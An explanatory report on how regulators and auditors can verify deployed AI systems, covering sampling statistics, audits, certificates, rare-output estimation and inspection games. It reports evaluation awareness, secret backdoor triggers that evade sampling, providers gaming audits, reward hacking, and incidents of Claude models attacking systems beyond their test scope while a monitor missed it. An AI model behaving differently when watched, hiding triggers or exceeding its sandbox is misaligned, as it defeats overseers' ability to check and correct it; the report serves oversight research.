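# Limits of sampling, audits and certificates in verifying deployed AI systems

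## Three ways of checking a deployed AI system

Verifying a deployed AI system means finding out whether a system already in public use behaves as a law, a contract or its maker's promises require. Regulators, audit firms, researchers, journalists and customers who want to know what they are buying all do this work. Hardly any of them can watch the whole system, so they look at some of its answers, examine the company behind it, or rely on a statement from somebody who has done so. These methods come mostly from financial auditing and product certification, and their use on AI is far from settled. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside such companies, Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

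Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day. A safety rule forbids the chatbot to give anyone workable instructions for making a poison gas, and a regulator must decide whether the chatbot follows the rule. This scale is realistic. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. The company is the *provider*, the organisation that builds or runs the system. The regulator is the *auditor*, meaning any outside party that checks the system, such as a public authority, a hired firm or a researcher.

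The regulator has to use evidence of the chatbot's past behavior to make a decision about what it will do next month. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for showing that things meet stated requirements, distinguishes *verification*, which confirms a claim about events that have already occurred, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Samples, audits and certificates rely on quite different inferences to get from what the chatbot did to what it will do.

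### What each method takes in and what it concludes

A *sample* is a selection of cases that an auditor examines to conclude something about all of them. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an example. An auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole list. The regulator can estimate an AI system's violations the same way. If 10,000 answers drawn at random from yesterday's billion contain two violations, the best estimate for the day is 200,000 violations.

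This inference is statistical, and it holds only if every answer had a chance of being selected. A regulator who draws from a list the company prepared, or who makes up test questions, is not sampling the chatbot's daily work. The cases the auditor examines, however they were chosen, are called the *audit set*.

An *audit* draws on more evidence than a sample. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes it as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, and ISO/IEC's definition adds that somebody must set the requirements beforehand. The regulator may draw samples as part of an audit, but may also read the company's own test results, interview its engineers and go through its records of past incidents. The regulator then judges how far the company and its chatbot meet the requirement. Much of the inference is causal. If the company trains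 and filters the chatbot in a way that ought to prevent violations, and its staff follow the procedure, then the answers nobody read are probably in order too. This reasoning extends to situations that have not yet come up, which a sample of past answers cannot cover. But it fails if the procedure is ineffective, however closely the company follows it.

How much an auditor can learn depends on what they can access. In a *black-box audit*, the auditor sees only the system's answers to queries, not its code, weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or records. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least this much access, partly because evidence from queries can be clearly attributed to the system itself. They acknowledge that such an audit cannot show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

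Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The regulator therefore has to choose the presumption before looking at any evidence. When the evidence is thin, the company passes if the regulator presumed that the chatbot keeps the rule, but is left without approval if the regulator presumed that it does not.

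The wording of the requirement matters just as much. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program used in the US criminal justice system to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the program discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer used the same data to reply that its scores satisfied another notion of fairness, calibration across groups. Our regulator would have the same problem with the word "workable".

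A *certificate* is an assessor's statement that a named system or organisation met a named standard on a given date. It reports the positive result of an assessment, within a stated scope, but adds no new evidence. Readers who were not present at the assessment must draw their own conclusions from it. A hospital that relies on a certificate when buying the chatbot assumes that the assessor was competent and independent, that the standard covers what the hospital cares about, and that the chatbot it uses is still the one the assessor saw. ISO/IEC note that the assurance in such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

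An auditor's label is not a reliable guide to its independence, because definitions differ. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, including regulators and journalists, and call a hired firm "external". ISO/IEC's vocabulary classes regulators as second parties because they represent the interests of users. A reader who sees "third-party audit" on a company's website may therefore still need to find out who paid for it.

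### The model, the product and the organisation

So far "the chatbot" has meant several things. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The *product* is what people use, which includes the model, the company's standing instructions to it, filters, search tools and other software. The *organisation* is the company, including its staff, security and process for deciding what to release. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes a separate kind of audit for each, and argues that the three audits give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them.

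A model's test results may not hold for a product built on it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of wrapping software, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the wrappers changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task into pieces, hands them to several copies of the model and merges the results, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

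The average combines larger changes in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, this wrapper lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of this difference comes from the test rather than the models, because the splitting step often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The regulator could not tell this from the scores alone. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

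An experiment at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave once released. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause was a mismatch between the test environment, including its tools, and the real one, rather than the choice of conversations. With a perfect match, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

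Some problems cannot be found by examining either the model or the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *abstraction error* for the mistake of judging a whole system or company by one part of it. A company might run a more dangerous model internally that customers never use, or guard its weights so badly that a thief could run the model without any filter. The regulator could read the chatbot's public answers for years without discovering either problem.

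### Coverage and sensitivity

Two quantities describe how much a check can catch. *Coverage* is the share of inputs, uses and moments in time that the check can reach. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the check detects a failure when it examines one. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. In the PCAOB's terms, *sampling risk* is the risk that the items examined differ from the rest, and *nonsampling risk* includes the chance that an auditor examines a faulty document and misses the fault.

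The chance of detecting any single violation is the chance that the auditor looks at it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then recognises it. Suppose the chatbot breaks the rule once in a million answers, which makes 1,000 violations a day. The regulator reads 10,000 answers a day, drawn at random, or one in every 100,000, so each day's sample contains 0.01 violations on average. If the readers recognise 80 per cent of the violations they see, they will detect an average of 0.008 a day, or one every 125 days. Even perfect readers would take 100 days on average to detect one, and by then about 100,000 people would have received the instructions.

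When sensitivity is the weak point, reading more answers may not help at all. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who confirms the debts recorded in a company's books, which will not reveal a debt that nobody recorded, however many the auditor confirms. Similarly, a search for English keywords will not find instructions that the chatbot wrote in Tagalog.

Coverage depends on more than sample size. Williams and colleagues observe that starting from real conversations largely reduces the coverage problem to simulating enough of them and having a method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour. That holds for the traffic they drew on, but this traffic excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that calls the model directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They would have missed a failure that occurs only when someone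 uploads a chemistry paper, however many conversations they sampled.

### Three gaps between the check and the system in use

The regulator can sometimes check every possible input to a machine with a fixed set of inputs, but a chatbot has too many. By a rough count, requests of just 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10^80 combinations. If only one in 10^50 of them made sense, 10^30 would remain, and at a billion answers a day the chatbot would need 10^21 days to answer each of them once.

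Testing every input once would not be enough, either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, stresses that the same input can produce different outputs. Jones and colleagues measured how often a given query draws out a forbidden answer, either by repeating the query or by reading the probabilities off the model. They found many queries for which the chance was above zero but below one in a hundred. One acceptable answer is therefore weak evidence that the system will answer the same question acceptably next time. The auditor also cannot test only the inputs that matter, because the diversity of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

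The regulator might settle for having another AI model read every answer the chatbot has actually given. Williams and colleagues used AI graders in this way on about 1.3 million conversations. The chatbot in the example receives that many requests in under two minutes, so grading every answer would be expensive, though the cost may well fall. Even then, the grader would find a violation only after the user has the instructions, and only if it is sensitive enough. Every check leaves some *cases not looked at*, and these are the first gap.

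The next gap is *behaviour that changes because it is being observed*. Each inference above relies on the chatbot answering the regulator as it would answer anyone else. If it does not, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how it answers the regulator. Better readers do not help either, because the answers they see really are harmless.

The last is *change after the check*. The company swaps in a new model or edits its standing instructions, and users find new things to ask. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to list its *validity conditions*, the facts that must stay true for it to hold, such as the model version. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of a single model than between one model and its successor, so a new model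 may not be the most important reason for a fresh check. They caution that changes to the standing instructions blur the comparison, but the regulator has to deal with those changes too.

### Honest providers, strategic providers and models that react to tests

Suppose the regulator's 10,000 answers contain no violation. What that is worth depends on who, or what, was on the other side.

An *honest provider* does not tailor the chatbot to the check. Its violations are accidental and don't depend on where the regulator looks, so ordinary sampling theory applies, and the regulator can find more of them by looking more widely and skilfully. The provider can also help by handing over records or pointing out the uses that worry its engineers.

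A *strategic provider* chooses its behaviour based on how the auditor will check it. Vadlamani and colleagues mention two cases from outside AI. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly in the emissions test but not on the road, and Sun Microsystems' result on CaffeineMark, a software benchmark, was disputed in the 1990s. The company in the example could apply a strict filter to accounts that look like the regulator's. Less blatantly, it could fix the system's answers only to the kinds of question it expects in the test. Asking such a company more questions of the same sort would not help. The regulator needs questions that the company cannot predict or recognise, and evidence that the company does not control. Brundage and colleagues separate audits that can rule out error from those that can also rule out deception, and they place the second kind at a level of assurance that is not yet feasible.

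Even when the company is honest, a test can mislead because the model may react to being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some of the most advanced systems have shown they can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Krywko describes an experiment by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed was asking. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed the person worked at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do.

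Good faith on the company's part does not solve this, but it makes the defences easier to build. The company can supply real conversations for the tests, as OpenAI's researchers did for their own, or let the auditor study the model's internal workings. Experts disagree about how far observation of ordinary use can replace tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Unannounced sampling works well against Chiodo's concern, a model that behaves differently under test, but it can only find requests that somebody has already made. For a rule about poison gas, the regulator would prefer to find failures before anyone makes such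 a request.

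## What a random sample can and cannot show

Suppose the company behind the chatbot is honest, and the chatbot answers the regulator as it answers everyone else. The regulator draws 3,000 of yesterday's billion answers at random, reads them all and finds no instructions for making poison gas. Violations are probably rare, but the regulator still needs to know how common they could be without appearing in the sample.

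### The rule of three

Let p be the share of all answers that break the rule. A randomly chosen answer is clean with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier the company would have to be to get through with a clean sample. The regulator decides how much luck to allow for, conventionally 5 per cent, and looks for the p at which a clean sample has exactly that chance:

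(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of *n* answers contains no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/*n* at the 95 per cent confidence level. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean answers the limit is 0.1 per cent, or a million violations a day in a system that handles a billion requests a day. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the sample is also consistent with no violations.

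The 95 per cent means that if the chatbot's true rate of violations were above 0.1 per cent, at least 95 in 100 such samples would contain a violation. It is not the probability that this chatbot's rate is below 0.1 per cent. To calculate that probability, the regulator also needs a judgement, made before sampling, of how likely each rate is. A regulator who starts by treating every rate as equally likely gets almost the same limit, but one who has just received a credible complaint should not make that assumption.

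The limit does not depend on the service's billion daily requests. For a chatbot with a million requests a day, 3,000 clean answers give the same limit of 0.1 per cent, but this means at most 1,000 violations a day. A sample large enough for a small service can therefore be far too small for a popular one if the aim is to limit the number of people harmed. To divide the limit by ten, the regulator must read ten times as many answers. Lowering it to one violation a day for the larger service would take three billion clean answers, or three full days of its traffic.

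Random sampling works very well for common failures. If the chatbot broke the rule in 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain some violations, and the estimated rate would usually be within 0.4 percentage points of the true rate. Sampling becomes less informative when the sample is expected to contain only a handful of violations. For two violations in 10,000 answers, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 24,000 to 720,000 violations a day.

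The calculation also assumes that the regulator fixed the sample size beforehand and drew each answer independently. If the 3,000 answers come from 300 long conversations, and a conversation that goes wrong tends to go wrong throughout, the regulator effectively has closer to 300 observations and a limit closer to 1 per cent. A regulator who checks the results every day and uses them to decide when to stop needs tests designed for repeated looks.

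### Readers who miss violations

So far the readers have recognised every violation they read. If they recognise one only with probability d, the sensitivity of the check, then each answer has a probability of pd of being a violation that somebody notices. The chance that nobody notices anything in n answers is (1 − pd)^n, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

At a billion requests a day, the number of daily violations that a clean result leaves possible is as follows.

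| Answers read, none flagged | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 million | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 | 2 | 100 |

A sensitivity as low as 1 per cent can occur in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines tests in which the company's Claude models attacked real computer systems that the tests should have kept out of reach. Anthropic later ran a monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous conduct, on the record of one such attack by Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor therefore treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning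 and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

These are rates per action within a single run, so the regulator cannot use them directly in the formula. A long attack also gives a monitor many chances to flag something, though in this case Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident altogether. Still, d changed by a factor of about 50 when the only difference was the material given to the grader.

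The regulator can estimate d by planting known violations among the items the readers review and counting how many they catch. The rule of three applies here too, so readers who catch all 30 planted violations may still be missing up to about 10 per cent of violations like them. The estimate holds only for violations that resemble the planted ones. If the readers cannot recognise a kind of violation at all, d is zero for that kind and the formula sets no limit.

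A more sensitive grader also tends to raise more false alarms, which matter a lot when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the day's billion answers are violations, and an automatic grader catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000. It would flag 800 real violations and about a million harmless answers, and someone would have to sort them. Anthropic leaves some of its most sensitive filters out of cybersecurity tests because of their high flag rate.

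### Failures concentrated in a small group

An average can hide where the failures are. Suppose instead that the chatbot must label every answer as machine-generated, and a software fault removes the label in one language that accounts for 0.1 per cent of traffic. A random sample of 1,000 answers will contain one answer in that language on average, but about 37 per cent of such samples (0.999^1,000) will contain none. Those samples would miss the fault, even though it affects a million answers a day and every user of the language.

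The standard fix is *stratified sampling*, in which the regulator divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number of cases from each. To get the overall failure rate, the regulator weights each group's rate by its share of traffic. In the labelling example, one answer in the affected language is enough to expose the fault.

Sampling more heavily from a rare language can leave the overall estimate almost as precise. If one answer in 1,000 is in that language, a simple random sample of 3,000 answers would contain about three, and three clean answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. If the regulator instead takes 300 answers from the language and 2,700 from everything else, and all are clean, the upper limit on the language's failure rate drops to 1 per cent. The overall limit rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, because the sample includes slightly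 fewer answers from the rest of the traffic.

However, the required sample grows with the number of groups. A hundred languages crossed with 20 topics make 2,000 groups, and taking 300 answers from each means reading 600,000. Before anyone reads the answers, the regulator also has to know which characteristics might matter, how much traffic each group accounts for, and which group each request belongs to.

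Choosing the characteristics is the hardest part, because no one can draw a sample from a group that nobody has thought of. Anthropic tested its models extensively before release, but admits that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Its models went wrong under that combination of conditions.

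*Risk-weighted sampling* goes further in the same direction and draws each case with a probability that reflects how dangerous it looks. The sample is then deliberately unrepresentative, and the regulator has to correct for that. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the correction under its usual name, *importance sampling*. Let f(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary traffic and g(x) the probability with which the regulator draws it. Then

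failure rate = average over the cases drawn of [f(x)/g(x)] × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the case fails and 0 if it does not. A case that the regulator was ten times as likely to draw as ordinary sampling would have been counts for a tenth.

In the earlier poison-gas example, with 1,000 violations a day and 10,000 answers read, a plain random sample contained an average of 0.01 violations a day. Suppose a filter marks 1 per cent of the traffic as related to chemistry, and 900 of the 1,000 violations fall in that part. If the regulator draws half the sample from there, the sample will contain 0.45 violations a day, 45 times as many. If readers recognise 80 per cent of the violations they see, the regulator will detect one about every three days instead of every 125.

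Each violation found in the chemistry half of the sample stands for 2,000 in the full traffic, but one found in the other half stands for 198,000, so a single discovery there would raise the estimate from a few thousand to around 200,000. If the regulator stops sampling the unmarked traffic, the estimate will leave out any violations there. If the whole sample is clean, the regulator has learned less about the total than from a plain sample of the same size, because only 5,000 answers cover 99 per cent of the traffic and the limit is 0.06 per cent instead of 0.03. Risk-weighting therefore helps an auditor find violations when they have a fair idea of where to look, but it is a rather poor way to show that there are none.

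### Forecasting from answers that were all clean

The calculations so far count each answer as either clean or a violation. This discards information, since a query that came close to producing a violation is more worrying than one that did not. Jones and colleagues recover some of that information by using the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to a given query shows the forbidden behaviour.

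Small probabilities add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chance of at least one violation when the model answers each query once is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation, the probability of at least one violation is 0.63, although none of the queries would look dangerous in a test. The queries with the highest probabilities usually contribute most of the risk, so the forecasting method concentrates on those. It estimates the highest probability likely to occur among 100,000 queries from measurements on perhaps 1,000.

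The elicitation probabilities first need a change of scale. For a query with probability q, define the score

ψ = −log(−log q)

which rises as q rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, and in its tail the logarithm of S is approximately a straight line:

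log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

The worst query among n is roughly the one whose score only 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives its score, and reversing the change of scale gives its elicitation probability:

ψₙ ≈ −(log n + b)/a

qₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Jones and colleagues fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. The fit implies that −log qₙ shrinks by a constant factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 100,000. Then −log qₙ has fallen from 6 to 5, so each further tenfold step multiplies it by five-sixths. The worst query in 100,000 should then succeed about once in 3,000 attempts, and the worst in a million about once in 780. For the worst in a billion, the line would give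 one in 47, so a user who resubmitted that query repeatedly would have a good chance of success.

To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model without the usual refusal training write queries asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, 100,000 from each prompt. They measured how likely each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each) was to respond to each query with a particular harmful text. They then split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They made forecasts using only the test sets and checked them against the simulated deployments.

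The forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time in the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. These forecasts used the Gumbel method, which fits a line to the top ten scores. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

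An error of a factor of ten may be small enough for deciding whether a danger deserves more work, but some forecasts missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The researchers warn that a forecast based on ten data points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and they give no margin of error. A regulator using the method would want to repeat it on several independent test sets to see how much the forecasts differ.

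In most of the experiment, the "violation" was one fixed sentence or keyword, because its probability can be computed directly from the model without generating any text, but real instructions can take many forms. For a more realistic version, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and checked the answers for a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts were fairly accurate, and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its attempts. But this was a large test, requiring at least a million answers.

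This approach assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. The rule of three needs this assumption too, but a regulator who samples actual traffic automatically meets it, at least for the day sampled. A forecast based on queries written by a language model has no such guarantee. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that users will find new applications and that attackers adapt their queries to the model. They also tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and it is unknown whether the line stays straight that far.

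### Estimating one rare answer with fewer samples

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repetition takes a lot of computation, and several research groups have tried to reduce it. Wu and Hilton set up the basic test in 2024 with very small language models. They picked output words that the models produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs, and established the true rates with about 4.3 billion inputs each. They limited their estimation methods to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these words even once.

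Importance sampling did best. It searched for inputs that made the word more likely and then corrected for the search, as in the formula above. The other family of methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated into its tail. This also beat plain sampling and, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need an example of the failure. When an example is very hard to find, importance sampling tends to return an estimate of zero.

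More recent work studies answers that are actually harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. The method samples from an unsafe copy of the model, made by shifting its internal activations, and corrects for how much more often the copy produces harmful answers. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 30,000 answers, 60 times as many, just to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such event.

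Savings this large do not seem to carry over to every setting. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the unaltered model to generate many answers to one prompt in parallel. At intervals they sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely each seems to end badly, then copy promising ones in sparse groups and drop some from crowded groups. Each unfinished answer carries a weight, and copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is correct on average however badly the sorting works.

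Bad sorting makes the estimate more erratic. On a small model that writes children's stories, Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of a toxic continuation that occurs about once in 80,000 attempts. With the best sorting, which used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, each of the method's samples was worth 2.16 plain samples. With the toxicity score alone, each was worth only 0.38, and with random sorting, 0.18. Even with the best sorting, the spread of the estimates from run to run was larger than the probability itself. They also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt, and the spread they report works out to about 0.6 plain samples per sample, so plain sampling would have been better. This was one prompt on a tiny model, in a comparison run by a competitor, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

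A second experiment is more relevant to the regulator's trouble with the word "workable". Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of toxic stories under one definition, then loosened the definition, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Most versions of their own method stayed within about 2 per cent of the true rate when reusing their old samples. The unsafe-copy method had concentrated its samples on the original definition, and its estimate was 58 per cent too low when it reused them. An auditor who expects disputes about what counts as a violation therefore has good reason to keep samples that do not depend on one definition.

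Estimators also err in different directions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones, as when a one-in-a-million event is treated as six successive one-in-ten steps. On small models, this generally did better than the strongest older method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A regulator would presumably accept some overestimation of the chance that a model gives poison-gas instructions, but might not accept it for a minor fault that could lead to an expensive recall.

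All these methods estimate something narrower than what the regulator wants to know. The two newer methods that work with harmful text estimate the risk of one prompt at a time, whereas the regulator wants the rate over a billion different requests. Jones and colleagues propose using such methods to supply the elicitation probabilities that the Gumbel method extrapolates from. Most of the methods also need the model's activations or other internal data, which a black-box auditor cannot access. An honest company can run them and share the results, but the regulator then has to trust the company's work.

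### Anthropic's search of its own records

When failures are rare enough, investigators usually search where a failure seems possible instead of sampling at random. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three incidents involving six runs.

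Choosing the 141,006 runs by risk rather than at random made the discovery possible, but it also means the result cannot be generalized to other runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, the roughly 481 million transcripts Anthropic later searched should have contained some 20,000 such runs, but the search found seven. If those seven are all there are, a random sample of 141,006 from the 481 million would have had about one chance in 500 of including any of them.

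Anthropic used an AI agent to search the large volume of material quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August, scanned them and identified a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because its transcript was not among them.

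Anthropic widened the search only after this, to 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

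A clean result from 481 million records is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the search's sensitivity, which is uncertain. If the search recognised every incident, the result would be extremely strong evidence. The search found all four known incidents, but by the same calculation as for a clean sample, that is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47 per cent. Even this figure is probably generous, because the known incidents were those that earlier searches could find. The initial scan would have missed any incident that left none of the expected traces.

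Anthropic could check for this by reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the scan set aside. But 3,000 clean transcripts would still be consistent with up to 472,000 bad ones, so a second search that selects records in a different way may be a better use of the effort. The fourth incident surfaced in roughly this way, when Anthropic's staff noticed the missing transcripts while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation organisation that had agreed to review the case.

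## Sampling against an opponent who chooses where to fail

Anthropic's investigators were looking for accidents that the company wanted to find. A strategic provider, by contrast, decides how many violations to commit and where, and it often knows something about how the regulator will search. Sampling theory still helps the regulator, but only where its guarantees come from the regulator's own random choices.

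### Fifty cases out of a thousand

Suppose the company must investigate every complaint about a dangerous answer but saves money whenever it closes one without investigating. This month it has 1,000 complaints on file. The regulator inspects 50 of them, chosen at random and in secret, and recognises every neglected complaint among the 50.

If the company neglects one complaint, the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of inspecting it. If the company neglects ten, the chance that all ten escape is

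(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60

so the regulator catches at least one about 40 per cent of the time. The company would have to neglect 57 complaints before that chance reached 95 per cent. If the company knows which 50 files the regulator will open, it can handle those properly and neglect the other 950 at no risk.

If the draw is random and secret, it doesn't matter which ten complaints the company neglects, because every group of ten is equally likely to escape the sample. The rule of three therefore still holds against a strategic provider. If fifty sampled files are all clean, the upper limit is about 6 per cent, or 60 complaints. But a strategic provider can deliberately neglect complaints up to that limit, whereas accidental failures have no tendency to rise towards it.

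Other calculations don't hold at all, because they assume that failures occur at random. The PCAOB's auditor examined every twentieth item on a list of 1,000. If the regulator does the same, starting from a random file among the first 20, each complaint still has a 5 per cent chance of inspection. If ten neglected complaints were scattered at random, the regulator would catch at least one about 40 per cent of the time. But a company that knows the method can neglect complaints 7, 27, 47 and so on up to 187. The regulator then sees either all ten or none, and the chance of catching the company drops to 5 per cent.

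### Failures behind a secret trigger

The company, or a rogue employee, might make the chatbot misbehave only when a request contains a particular secret string, called a *trigger*. If the string is 64 bits long, meaning 64 binary digits chosen at random, it has

2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19

possible values. A regulator who sent a billion test queries a day, each with a different string, would need about 50 million years to try them all. A billion random queries would have a one in 18 billion chance of including the right one. The trigger need not look strange, either, since five words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow even more combinations.

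After a billion clean answers, the rule of three correctly puts the failure rate on random queries below three in a billion. But anyone who knows the trigger can produce the failure every time, so the danger hardly depends on that rate. Forecasting from near misses, as Jones and colleagues do, does not help if the chatbot behaves normally on every string except the trigger, because the test queries then contain no near misses.

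Sampling real traffic works somewhat better, because whoever uses the trigger has to send it, and its length no longer matters. But if people use it ten times a day, a regulator who reads 10,000 of each day's billion answers will find one such use about every 27 years on average. No feasible number of random queries makes up for this. The regulator would need other evidence, such as the company's code and training records or a tip from an insider.

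### The inspection game

A sample that usually misses a small violation may still deter it if the company would lose enough by being caught. Game theorists study this trade-off in *inspection games*. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) traces these games to work from 1962 and 1963 on monitoring arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers have since applied them to tax, accounting and environmental inspections.

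In the simplest version, the company chooses whether to violate a rule, and the regulator chooses whether to inspect. The company gains *b* from a violation the regulator misses and loses *F* from one the regulator catches. An inspection costs the regulator *c*, and catching a violation is worth *r*, which is more than *c*. Each cell of the table gives the company's payoff first and the regulator's second.

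| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | −F, r − c | b, 0 |
| Company complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the company complies and the inspections waste money. If the regulator then stops, the company starts breaking the rules, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities set so that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

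Let y be the probability of an inspection. A violation earns the company (1 − y)b − yF on average, and compliance earns zero. These are equal when

y = b/(b + F)

Let x be the probability of a violation. An inspection earns the regulator xr − c on average, which is zero when

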